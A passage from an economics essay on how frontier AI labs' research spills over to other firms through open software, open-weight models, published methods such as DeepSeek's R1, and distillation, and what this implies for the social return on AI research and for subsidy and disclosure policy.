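ChatGPT appeared two months after the announcement, and the boom that followed gave every chipmaker a reason to improve its AI software. Yue and Nagle therefore compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, which Google still controlled, and found no similar increase there. This is some evidence that the boom doesn't explain PyTorch's increase, but TensorFlow was already in decline. They estimate that contributors from companies that don't make chips were less than half as active on TensorFlow after September 2022 as before. Chipmakers may have shifted their effort to PyTorch because TensorFlow was declining, and might have done so even if Meta had kept control.

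The study also shows how hard it is to separate rivals from other users. Google competes with Meta for advertisers, but nearly all the code it contributes to PyTorch makes the framework run on the AI chips that Google rents out, so here it is acting like a supplier. Meta benefits too, because more kinds of chip can now run its software.

According to Jiao and colleagues' summary, a 2023 study by Coleman, Fronk and Valentine found that companies sharing code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and exchange software, gained from outsiders' improvements to the code and from wide use of their technology. Their managers also learned things that helped them invest better. Companies active on GitHub also patented extensively, which suggests that they didn't regard sharing code as a substitute for patents. These gains all go to the firm that shares the code. Gains to outsiders are harder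 to study, because an outsider that downloads code and never contributes anything back leaves little for researchers to measure.

### Models anyone can download

A firm that reads a paper about a training method still has to train a model. If it downloads open weights (a model's trained parameters) instead, it gets the product of the training, the data cleaning and all the failed attempts. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and the developer can't later raise the price or withdraw the hospital's copy. But, as with Gemma, a firm can't learn how to build a better model from the weights alone.

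How much firms gain from free, open models depends on how good those models are compared with closed ones, which firms can only rent. Researchers usually express the difference as the time since the best closed models performed as well as the best open ones do now. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on it. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on this measure.

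Estimates differ by subject as well as by date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made its own for cybersecurity.

| When reported | What the tests covered | Source | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | Epoch AI | 4 months |
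| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

Open models may lag further behind closed ones than the general figures suggest. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, a leading open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was still significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

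When open models lag only briefly behind closed ones, firms soon get free access to capabilities they previously had to pay for. A short lag doesn't show that the open models' developers learned from the closed labs, since those developers could have made the same progress on their own.

Evidence on how widely firms use these models is much weaker. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue, surely with some exaggeration, that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the most famous open model of early 2025. But they think newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that firms now pay Anthropic for. Chinese models are also popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, but Epoch AI cautions that OpenRouter's traffic is unrepresentative because, for example, most Claude users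 don't go through it. More representative traffic figures would still miss firms that run the models on their own computers.

The supply of open models depends on a few companies' plans. Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success with R1. Meta argued in 2024 that open models were the way forward, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark without its weights. It reportedly plans to offer open versions of its new models eventually.

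### From o1 to R1

A product can inform competitors even when its maker explains little. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training process rewards the good ones. It also published charts showing that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to work on a problem. OpenAI withheld the details and hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

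So rivals knew that the approach worked and that spending more on it brought better results. That can help a lab a great deal in deciding which of twenty ideas to use its computing power on. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved once one had shown it was possible.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after the o1 preview, with open weights and a paper on its method. The core of the method is simple. The model writes several answers to a problem, such as a maths question with a known solution, and software checks each one. The training process then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

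score = (answer's reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right one and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem.

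How much DeepSeek owed to OpenAI is not documented, although the sequence of releases and DeepSeek's published method are. DeepSeek had published this scoring rule in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it didn't get the rule from OpenAI. Seeing o1 may have persuaded DeepSeek to use the rule on a much larger scale, or DeepSeek may have been about to do so anyway. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek also trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers have said that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning from those models, although its underlying model had been trained on web text that included AI-written material.

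Other labs released reasoning models within months of o1, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computation of o1, but its figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch AI also cites AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little about it at that point.

Knowing that something is possible doesn't replace research, though. Epoch AI points out that a lab that understood a rival's method immediately would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use far more computing power on experiments than on training their final models, which they wouldn't do if they could copy everything they needed. But they would also need that computing power if they had to experiment to understand other labs' work, so it doesn't show that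 they learn little from other labs.

### Learning from a model's answers

A competitor can also train a model on a product's answers, which is what AI companies now usually mean by distillation. This use of the word is a little loose, because Hinton's 2015 method used all the probabilities that a large model assigned, while a paying customer often sees only the text.

DeepSeek demonstrated the technique openly by training smaller models from Alibaba's open Qwen family on R1's answers. The table gives some of the results Epoch AI collected, as the percentage of questions each model got right.

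| Model | Competition maths (AIME) | Broader maths (MATH) | Advanced science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest of these Qwen models came close to R1. The smallest kept most of R1's ability on the broader maths test but lost more than half of it on the other two tests. Distillation matched ordinary training that used more than a hundred times as much computing power on that maths test, but only several times as much on the science questions. Epoch AI guesses that, across many tasks at once, distillation reduces the computing power needed for training by several times, but doubts that this is enough to make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power.

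A customer who buys a model's answers pays for running the model and perhaps for a small part of the research behind it. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. If the price were, for illustration, $15 per million tokens, those tokens would have cost $1.5 million. A lab that gained a few months of progress for that sum would have received a large spillover.

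The public evidence that particular companies have distilled their rivals' models consists mostly of accusations. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. According to a personal blog post, *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, a White House official later accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5 but gave no public proof. Moonshot replied that it had released K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 appeared, and that this was too little time to train a leading model on Fable 5.

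Neither side's public argument is conclusive. Thirty-seven days is too short to train a large model from the beginning, but a lab can add new material late in training, and this one could have used answers from earlier Claude models. People have noticed that K3 and Claude give similar answers, but the web contains a lot of text that Claude wrote, and any model that learns from the web will pick up some of it. The companies' own records would be much better evidence, but outsiders can't see them.

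### How much patent figures leave out

Patent citations probably miss most of the firms that benefit from corporate machine-learning research. Igna and Venturini's study of European firms with AI patents covered only 409 firms over 21 years, while 18,000 organisations had used PyTorch within six years of its release. The two counts differ in region and period, and the second includes organisations that aren't firms. Even so, probably only a small minority of the firms that use PyTorch have ever cited a Meta paper in a patent.

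The monetary value of the spillovers that patents miss is unknown. A few rivals, which do apply for patents, may gain more than thousands of small users combined. Adding up the gains from each route would also count some of them twice. For example, a start-up might read DeepSeek's paper, download R1 and run it with PyTorch, and no one could say how much of its profit came from each. So no sound multiplier can convert a count of patent citations into a total.

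Patents also give a distorted picture of who benefits. Departing researchers and distillation mainly help firms that build competing models, while software and open weights help almost anyone with a programmer. A study that looked only at patents would miss most of those who benefit from software and open weights.

Arora and colleagues find that firms publish less when rivals' patents cite their papers. Rivals that cite a firm's papers more often may also hire more of its staff and study its products more closely. Citations would then be a proxy for all three routes, and the firm may be reacting to the knowledge it loses through all of them, even though publishing less would stop only part of that loss.

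### When a firm closes one route

If DeepMind delays a paper, the researchers who know its contents become more valuable to OpenAI, which may offer them more to leave. A delay can therefore cause knowledge to spread through hiring instead of through papers. DeepMind's use of both embargoes and noncompetes makes sense if its managers expect this. No one seems to have measured how large this shift is.

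Knowledge that spreads through hiring or reconstruction instead of a paper is unlikely to reach the same firms. OpenAI can outbid DeepMind for a researcher or spend heavily on reconstructing a method, but a bank or a hospital-software company can do neither and would have relied on the paper. Secrecy may therefore do more harm to firms that don't compete with DeepMind than to the rivals it is aimed at.

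Routes can also reinforce each other, so closing one may weaken the rest. Open weights are easier to improve when a paper explains how the developer trained them, and a newly hired researcher is more useful if her colleagues have read her earlier work.

One lab's secrecy does less damage to smaller firms when another lab publishes a comparable method. OpenAI did not publish o1's training method, but four months later DeepSeek published a method that produced similar results. A bank that wanted to understand reasoning models was therefore delayed by only those months. This depended on at least one capable lab choosing to publish, and both Meta and Alibaba have recently shown signs of closing more of their models.

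## What spillovers imply for the social return on frontier AI research

DeepMind's managers weigh the effect on Google when they decide whether to hold back a paper, but the effect on everyone else may be much larger. A decision that suits the lab can therefore leave society much worse off.

### One project, published or kept secret

Suppose a lab spends $100 million on a better way to train models. The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars, for what happens if the lab publishes the method and if it doesn't.

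| | Published | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's earnings | 120 | 130 |
| Part of those earnings taken from rivals | −30 | −50 |
| Gains to other firms | +50 | +10 |
| Gains to users | +60 | +40 |
| Social benefit | 200 | 130 |
| Social benefit minus research cost | 100 | 30 |
| Lab's earnings minus research cost | 20 | 30 |

Keeping the method secret earns the lab $10 million more than publishing it would, but costs society $70 million. The social benefit excludes profit the lab takes from rivals, since their loss offsets its gain. Users are better off with publication because suppliers then compete on price.

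Other firms would be $60 million better off if the lab published, since they would gain $40 million more from the method and lose $20 million less to the lab. They could pay the lab $15 million to publish and everyone would gain. But each firm would rather let the others pay, and, as Arrow argued, none of them can judge the method before seeing it.

The lab's preference for secrecy is weak in this example. It would publish voluntarily if easier hiring or better products from its suppliers made publishing worth more than $10 million to it. But the pressure to keep research secret has probably grown. American companies' patents cited rivals' research about as often as the companies' own in 1990, and twice as often by 2015, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), which summarises work by Arora and colleagues.

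### Telling spillovers from business stealing

When one company's research succeeds, a competitor may both learn from it and lose customers to it. No company's accounts list this gain and loss separately, and the competitor's share price reflects only their combined effect.

*Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated these two effects by using the fact that a company doesn't always compete with the firms it can learn from. A draft with the same title (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2010) gave the example of IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel. All four patented in similar technologies, but only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola competed in semiconductors. Apple could therefore benefit from Intel's research without losing customers to Intel.

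They measured how close two firms are in technology by comparing their patents:

TECHᵢⱼ = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) ÷ (|Tᵢ| × |Tⱼ|)

Tᵢ lists the share of firm i's patents in each technology class. The dot means multiplying the two firms' shares in each class and adding the results. |Tᵢ| is the square root of the sum of firm i's squared shares, and dividing by this value for both firms keeps the score between 0 (no classes in common) and 1 (identical shares). If one firm has 80 percent of its patents in speech recognition and 20 percent in chips, and another has half in each, their score is 0.86.

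A firm's exposure to useful research is then the sum of all other firms' research stocks, weighted by closeness:

technology exposure of firm i = sum over all other firms j of (TECHᵢⱼ × Gⱼ)

Gⱼ is firm j's research stock, meaning its accumulated R&D spending after older spending has lost some of its value. Exposure to competitors' research has the same form, but uses the shares of each firm's sales in different industries (S) instead of its patents:

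SICᵢⱼ = (Sᵢ · Sⱼ) ÷ (|Sᵢ| × |Sⱼ|)

market exposure of firm i = sum over all other firms j of (SICᵢⱼ × Gⱼ)

Suppose firm A has two neighbours. Firm B has a research stock of $10 billion, a technology score of 0.9 with A and a market score of 0.1. Firm C has a research stock of $4 billion, a technology score of 0.2 and a market score of 0.8. A's technology exposure is (0.9 × 10) + (0.2 × 4) = $9.8 billion, and its market exposure is (0.1 × 10) + (0.8 × 4) = $4.2 billion. A mostly learns from extra research spending by B but mostly loses customers when C spends more.

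This method doesn't count citations, so it avoids the problem of lawyers citing papers that no inventor read. It can also pick up knowledge that staff take with them when they change jobs. But it provides no direct evidence of one firm using another's research. It assumes that knowledge flows in proportion to closeness, then tests whether firms with more exposure do better.

Common shocks, such as a promising new field, could produce the same result. Bloom and colleagues therefore used R&D tax credits, the method that Arora and colleagues later borrowed. The tax part of a firm's research cost is:

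tax price = (1 − credit rate − corporate tax rate) ÷ (1 − corporate tax rate)

With a corporate tax rate of 25 percent, raising the credit from 5 to 10 percent lowers the tax price from 0.93 to 0.87, making research about 7 percent cheaper. Bloom and colleagues weighted other firms' tax prices by their technological closeness to a company, then tested whether that company does better when a tax change makes research cheaper for firms with similar technology.

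### From exposure to a rate of return

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 listed American firms instead of 705 and extended its end date from 2001 to 2015. The percentages in the table are calculated from their main estimates.

| Outcome for the firm | 10% more technology exposure | 10% more market exposure |
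|---|---|---|
| Market value relative to assets | +3.1% | −0.8% |
| Patents, weighted by citations | +2.7% | −0.8% |
| Sales from the same staff and capital | +2.3% | No clear effect |

When Lucking and colleagues used the tax credits, the effect of technology exposure on market value fell by two-thirds. Much of that first estimate therefore probably reflects investors' enthusiasm for whole fields. The effect on sales didn't shrink, and it is the one that matters most for the social return. They calculated the returns as follows, where 2.345 is the typical ratio of a firm's sales to its research stock:

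- Private return: 2.345 × (0.015 + ½ × 0.086) = 13.6 percent
- Social return: 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent

The 0.015 is the effect of a firm's own research on its output, and the 0.231 is the effect of technology exposure on other firms' output. The 0.086 is the market value a firm loses to competitors' research. Lucking and colleagues use it to measure how much a firm's own research takes from its competitors, and they assume that half of the loss comes from lost output and half from lower prices.

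On these figures, business stealing makes up about 10 of the 13.6 points of private return. Spillovers make up about 54 of the 57.7 points of social return, so the reliability of the social return depends mostly on the estimate of spillovers. The calculation also assumes that all firms are the same size and equally linked to one another. Lucking and colleagues conclude that each $1 of R&D brings $4 of social benefit, but the 4 is the ratio of the social return to the private return.

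The estimate has moved a good deal between versions of the work.

| Version | Data | Private return | Social return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, 2010 draft | 1981–2001 | 20% | 38% |
| Bloom and colleagues, 2013 | 1981–2001 | 21% | 55% |
| Lucking and colleagues, 2019 | 1985–2015 | 14% | 58% |

The estimated social return rose by 17 percentage points between the draft and the published article, although the data covered the same years. This suggests that choices of method matter more than the margins of error. All three versions find that the social return is well above the private one, but they share two authors and most of their method, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

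*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, an earlier version of the update, reported that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from 3 to 4. That rise came mostly from a lower estimate of the private return. When the researchers let the estimates vary over time within the larger sample, both returns were about the same in 2015 as in 1985.

Spillovers measured by market value looked about 48 percent larger in the decade around the dot-com boom. Lucking and colleagues attribute this to exuberance about research-heavy firms. Economists who use share prices to measure spillovers during an AI boom could overestimate them for the same reason.

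### The whole economy at once

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid the problem of tracing who learned from whom. They imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves the year's research spending, about 2.7 percent of national income. But every later advance arrives a year late, so income is about 1.8 percent lower in every following year. The benefit of research relative to its cost is then:

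benefit per $1 = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ research share of income = (0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 = 13.3

If future income is discounted at 5 percent a year, a permanent 1.8 percent gain in income is worth 36 percent of one year's income today, which is 13.3 times what the research cost.

A sale that moves from one firm to another leaves national income unchanged, so national income already nets out business stealing. Total research spending includes failed and duplicate projects. The calculation also includes discoveries whose benefits spread too widely for studies of firms to trace, and Jones and Summers give machine learning as an example.

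The calculation is simple because it assumes that formal research produces all of the growth. Jones and Summers test how much the answer changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Benefit per $1 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.3 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Costs also include companies' net investment in buildings and equipment | $5.3 |
| Costs also include all growth in capital per worker | $4.0 |
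| Official figures overstate inflation by 0.65 points a year | $18.1 |

They conservatively estimate a benefit of about $5 per dollar spent, and say that counting health gains or benefits abroad could raise it above $20. If half of all growth came from sources other than research spending, such as workers improving with practice, the $4.0 estimate would fall to $2.0, still twice the cost.

These are average returns, but a government deciding whether to spend more needs to know the return on the next dollar, which could be much lower if the best ideas already have funding. In one of their harsher cases, doubling research effort produces only 17 percent more innovation, yet the next dollar still returns $3.7. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the high return depends on a second assumption. To match past growth despite such steeply diminishing returns, their model has to assume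 that each discovery makes later ones much easier.

### Whether frontier labs resemble the firms in the data

None of these studies measures the return on frontier AI research. Lucking and colleagues' data end in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, and come mostly from manufacturers. The only clear difference they found between sectors was that spillovers to productivity were about 35 percent larger among manufacturers than among other firms. Jones and Summers average the returns on research into everything from jet engines to vaccines, funded by governments as well as companies.

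The measure of technology exposure also ignores openness, because it counts how much a firm's neighbours spend on research and not whether they publish it. If Google doubled its research budget and stopped publishing, its measured contribution to other firms' exposure would still double. Using the 58 percent return therefore means assuming that firms share about as much as American companies typically did between 1985 and 2015.

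The formulas give a rough idea of how different AI labs would have to be for the conclusion to change. With everything else unchanged, business stealing would have to be more than five times as strong for the private return to exceed the social one. But if business stealing were only twice as strong, because the labs sell such similar products, and secrecy also cut spillovers by 63 percent, both returns would be about 24 percent and the labs would have no reason to do too little research. Nobody has measured either quantity for the labs, but both changes are plausible.

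Putting AI research to use may also be unusually expensive. An improved method for training very large models is worth little without chips and data centres, so Jones and Summers' lower estimates, which include the cost of new capital, are a better guide here than their $13.3 estimate.

### Prices, losses and AI patents

Falling prices are the most direct sign that users gain a lot. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. The cost of answering a million such questions would have fallen from about $300,000 to $400.

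That company has gained $299,600 only if it would have paid the old price. If it thought the answers were worth $5,000, it would have bought nothing in 2025, and its gain is $4,600. Cheaper chips also explain part of the fall in price, and a lab that copies a rival's method can lower prices without discovering anything. So the figures show that users pay far less for the same ability, but not how much of the saving comes from any one lab's research.

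The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The loss shows that OpenAI hasn't yet recovered its costs, which fits both a high social return and a low one. If customers value the products at more than they pay, investors are partly funding a benefit to customers, as we would expect if the social return were high and the private return low. But OpenAI would also make a loss if it were spending too much to win customers from Google and Anthropic, or paying now for research that will earn profits later.

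Some evidence comes from the AI patents of firms that apply the technology. In *The Value of AI Innovations in non-IT Firms*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied about 1.6 million patents granted to 3,184 listed firms between 2001 and 2023. They estimated each patent's value from the change in its owner's share price when the patent was granted. AI patents were worth about 6 percent more than other patents in the same industry, technology and year. They also received about 30 percent more citations from other patents, so other inventors may have built on them.

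"Non-IT" is a loose label here because it excludes only firms that mainly sell programming and data services. It includes makers of electronics, computers and industrial machinery, which own more than half of the AI patents.

Chen and colleagues also studied the effects of AlexNet, a neural network that researchers at the University of Toronto introduced in 2012 and that greatly improved image recognition. After its introduction, the value of AI patents rose by 32 percent among firms whose business was well suited to AI. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that a single advance in machine learning raised the value of companies' inventions. However, faster chips and larger datasets arrived in the same years and could also have contributed to the rise. And because AlexNet came from a university, the result is better evidence about public research than about corporate labs.

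They regard the private value of these patents as a lower limit on the benefit to society, because it leaves out what other firms learn. But they also found that firms with more AI patents later gained market share. Some of the private value may therefore be business taken from competitors, so the benefit to society could be smaller than the private value.

### When labs race

A race between labs can eliminate the social gain from research even when each lab has good reason to enter. In a variant of the invented project, two labs pursue the same method, and the winner earns $240 million, of which $150 million comes from rivals. Other firms still gain $50 million and users $60 million, so the social benefit is still 240 − 150 + 50 + 60 = $200 million. Each lab has an even chance of winning, so it expects to earn $120 million, more than its cost of $100 million, and both enter. Together they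 spend $200 million, which equals the social benefit and leaves no net gain, whereas a single lab would have left society $100 million ahead.

A second lab working on the same problem might succeed where the first fails, or find the method a year sooner. If both succeed, competition between them may lower prices. The second lab adds the least when both run the same experiments, which is more likely when neither publishes its failures.

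Some evidence suggests that companies respond to rivals' research by spending more on their own. Lucking and colleagues found that when a firm's competitors did 10 percent more research, the firm's own R&D tended to be about 0.5 percent higher relative to its sales. (Their text gives 5.4 percent, ten times what the estimate implies.) They found no clear response before 1995, but by 2010–15 it had grown to about 0.8 percent. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' finding about publication, since a firm can spend more on research while publishing less of it.

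Jones and Summers' total already includes the normal amount of duplication in the American economy. If AI labs duplicate one another's work more than other companies do, the return on their research will, all else equal, be lower than the economy-wide figures suggest.

### When harm spreads with the method

A method that makes a model better at finding flaws in software is useful to the companies that fix them and to the criminals who exploit them. To allow for this, the calculation needs another term:

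net social gain = lab's earnings − profit taken from rivals + gains to other firms and users − expected harm − research cost

Suppose misuse of the lab's method could cause $9 billion of damage, and the chance of this is 1 percent if the lab publishes the method and 0.1 percent if it keeps the method secret. The expected harm is then $90 million with publication and $9 million with secrecy.

| Chance of the harm if published / if secret | Net gain if published | Net gain if secret |
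|---|---|---|
| No harm | 100 | 30 |
| 0.5% / 0.1% | 55 | 21 |
| 1% / 0.1% | 10 | 21 |
| 1.5% / 0.5% | −35 | −15 |

Publication is better when the chance of harm is half a percent and worse when it is one percent. Few people could tell those two risks apart for a method that nobody has used yet. In the last row, society would be better off if the lab had never started, but the lab still earns a profit of 20 or 30 because other people bear the harm.

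The comparison depends on how much danger publication adds, not on how dangerous the method is. Publishing is worse only if it raises the expected harm by more than $70 million. If criminals would soon work out the method anyway, or could rent a model that uses it, secrecy prevents little harm. Publication can even reduce harm by helping outsiders find a model's weaknesses. But an estimate of harm from misuse leaves out the harm from speeding up a race between labs.

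Neither of the large estimates includes a term like this. Lucking and colleagues measure output at listed firms, and Jones and Summers measure national income. Both methods capture harm only if it has already happened and reduced output, so they leave out a small chance of a future disaster. For most research that omission probably matters little, but for frontier AI the missing term could outweigh all the others.

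### Subsidies, disclosure rules and public research

An ordinary research subsidy doesn't give the lab in the example a reason to publish. A 20 percent tax credit adds $20 million to its profit whether or not it keeps the method secret, so it still prefers secrecy. A subsidy can also do harm. Suppose the project costs $135 million instead of $100 million. Without a subsidy, the lab won't start it, because it would earn at most $130 million. A 10 percent credit makes the project profitable only if the lab keeps the method secret, in which case society gets a benefit of $130 million at a cost of $135 million. A $20 million grant paid only if the lab publishes would lead to a social benefit of $200 million.

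How strong the case for subsidies is depends on who benefits from published research:

- If most of the benefit goes to other firms, labs will do too little research, and the case is strong.
- If the publishing firm gets much of the benefit back, a subsidy will often pay for papers the firm would have published anyway.
- If only a few well-equipped firms can use the research, the money may do more good if it helps other companies hire engineers and rent computing power.
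- If gains to rivals lead firms to publish less, the government should tie the money to publication.

Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research had lower social returns, because these firms tend to work in niches where few others can use their research. The researchers took this as a reason to reconsider giving small firms more generous tax credits. The finding may not apply to AI start-ups, many of which work on the same technology as Google.

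A rule requiring labs to publish would gain society $70 million on the original project and still leave the lab a profit of $20 million. If the project cost $125 million, though, the lab would go ahead in secret but not under the rule, because publishing would earn it only $120 million. The rule would therefore prevent a project that would be worth $5 million to society if kept secret and $75 million if published. This risk is greatest if firms are as sensitive to rivals' gains as Arora and colleagues' results suggest. Where publishing is already more profitable than secrecy, the rule would have little effect on labs' profits or on what they publish.

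Letting labs delay publication, as DeepMind does with its strategic papers, would reduce what they lose by disclosing their work and do little harm to users who are slower to adopt it. If few firms can use a paper alone, a disclosure rule might also have to cover code or trained parameters, which would raise the risk of misuse. A government could require labs to disclose dangerous methods to independent evaluators instead of the public. That would help with safety but produce almost no spillover.

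Public research avoids part of the problem, because a university doesn't lose customers when a company uses its findings. The Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) estimates a gross social return of 140 to 210 percent on non-defence public research. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, warn that cutting this kind of funding could hurt productivity and growth more than earlier rounds of deficit reduction did. These results cover fields such as health and energy as well as science in general, so they are limited evidence of what a public AI lab would achieve.

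The case for public AI research is strongest if companies are becoming more secretive, because public research could replace some of what they no longer publish. It is weaker if they still have good reasons to publish, because public money might duplicate their work. Universities would also need far more computing power to study the largest models. If only well-equipped firms can use the results, large companies would get most of the benefits unless smaller ones got help. A public lab that found a dangerous method would face the same choice as a company about whether to publish it, although the lab would have no profits to protect.
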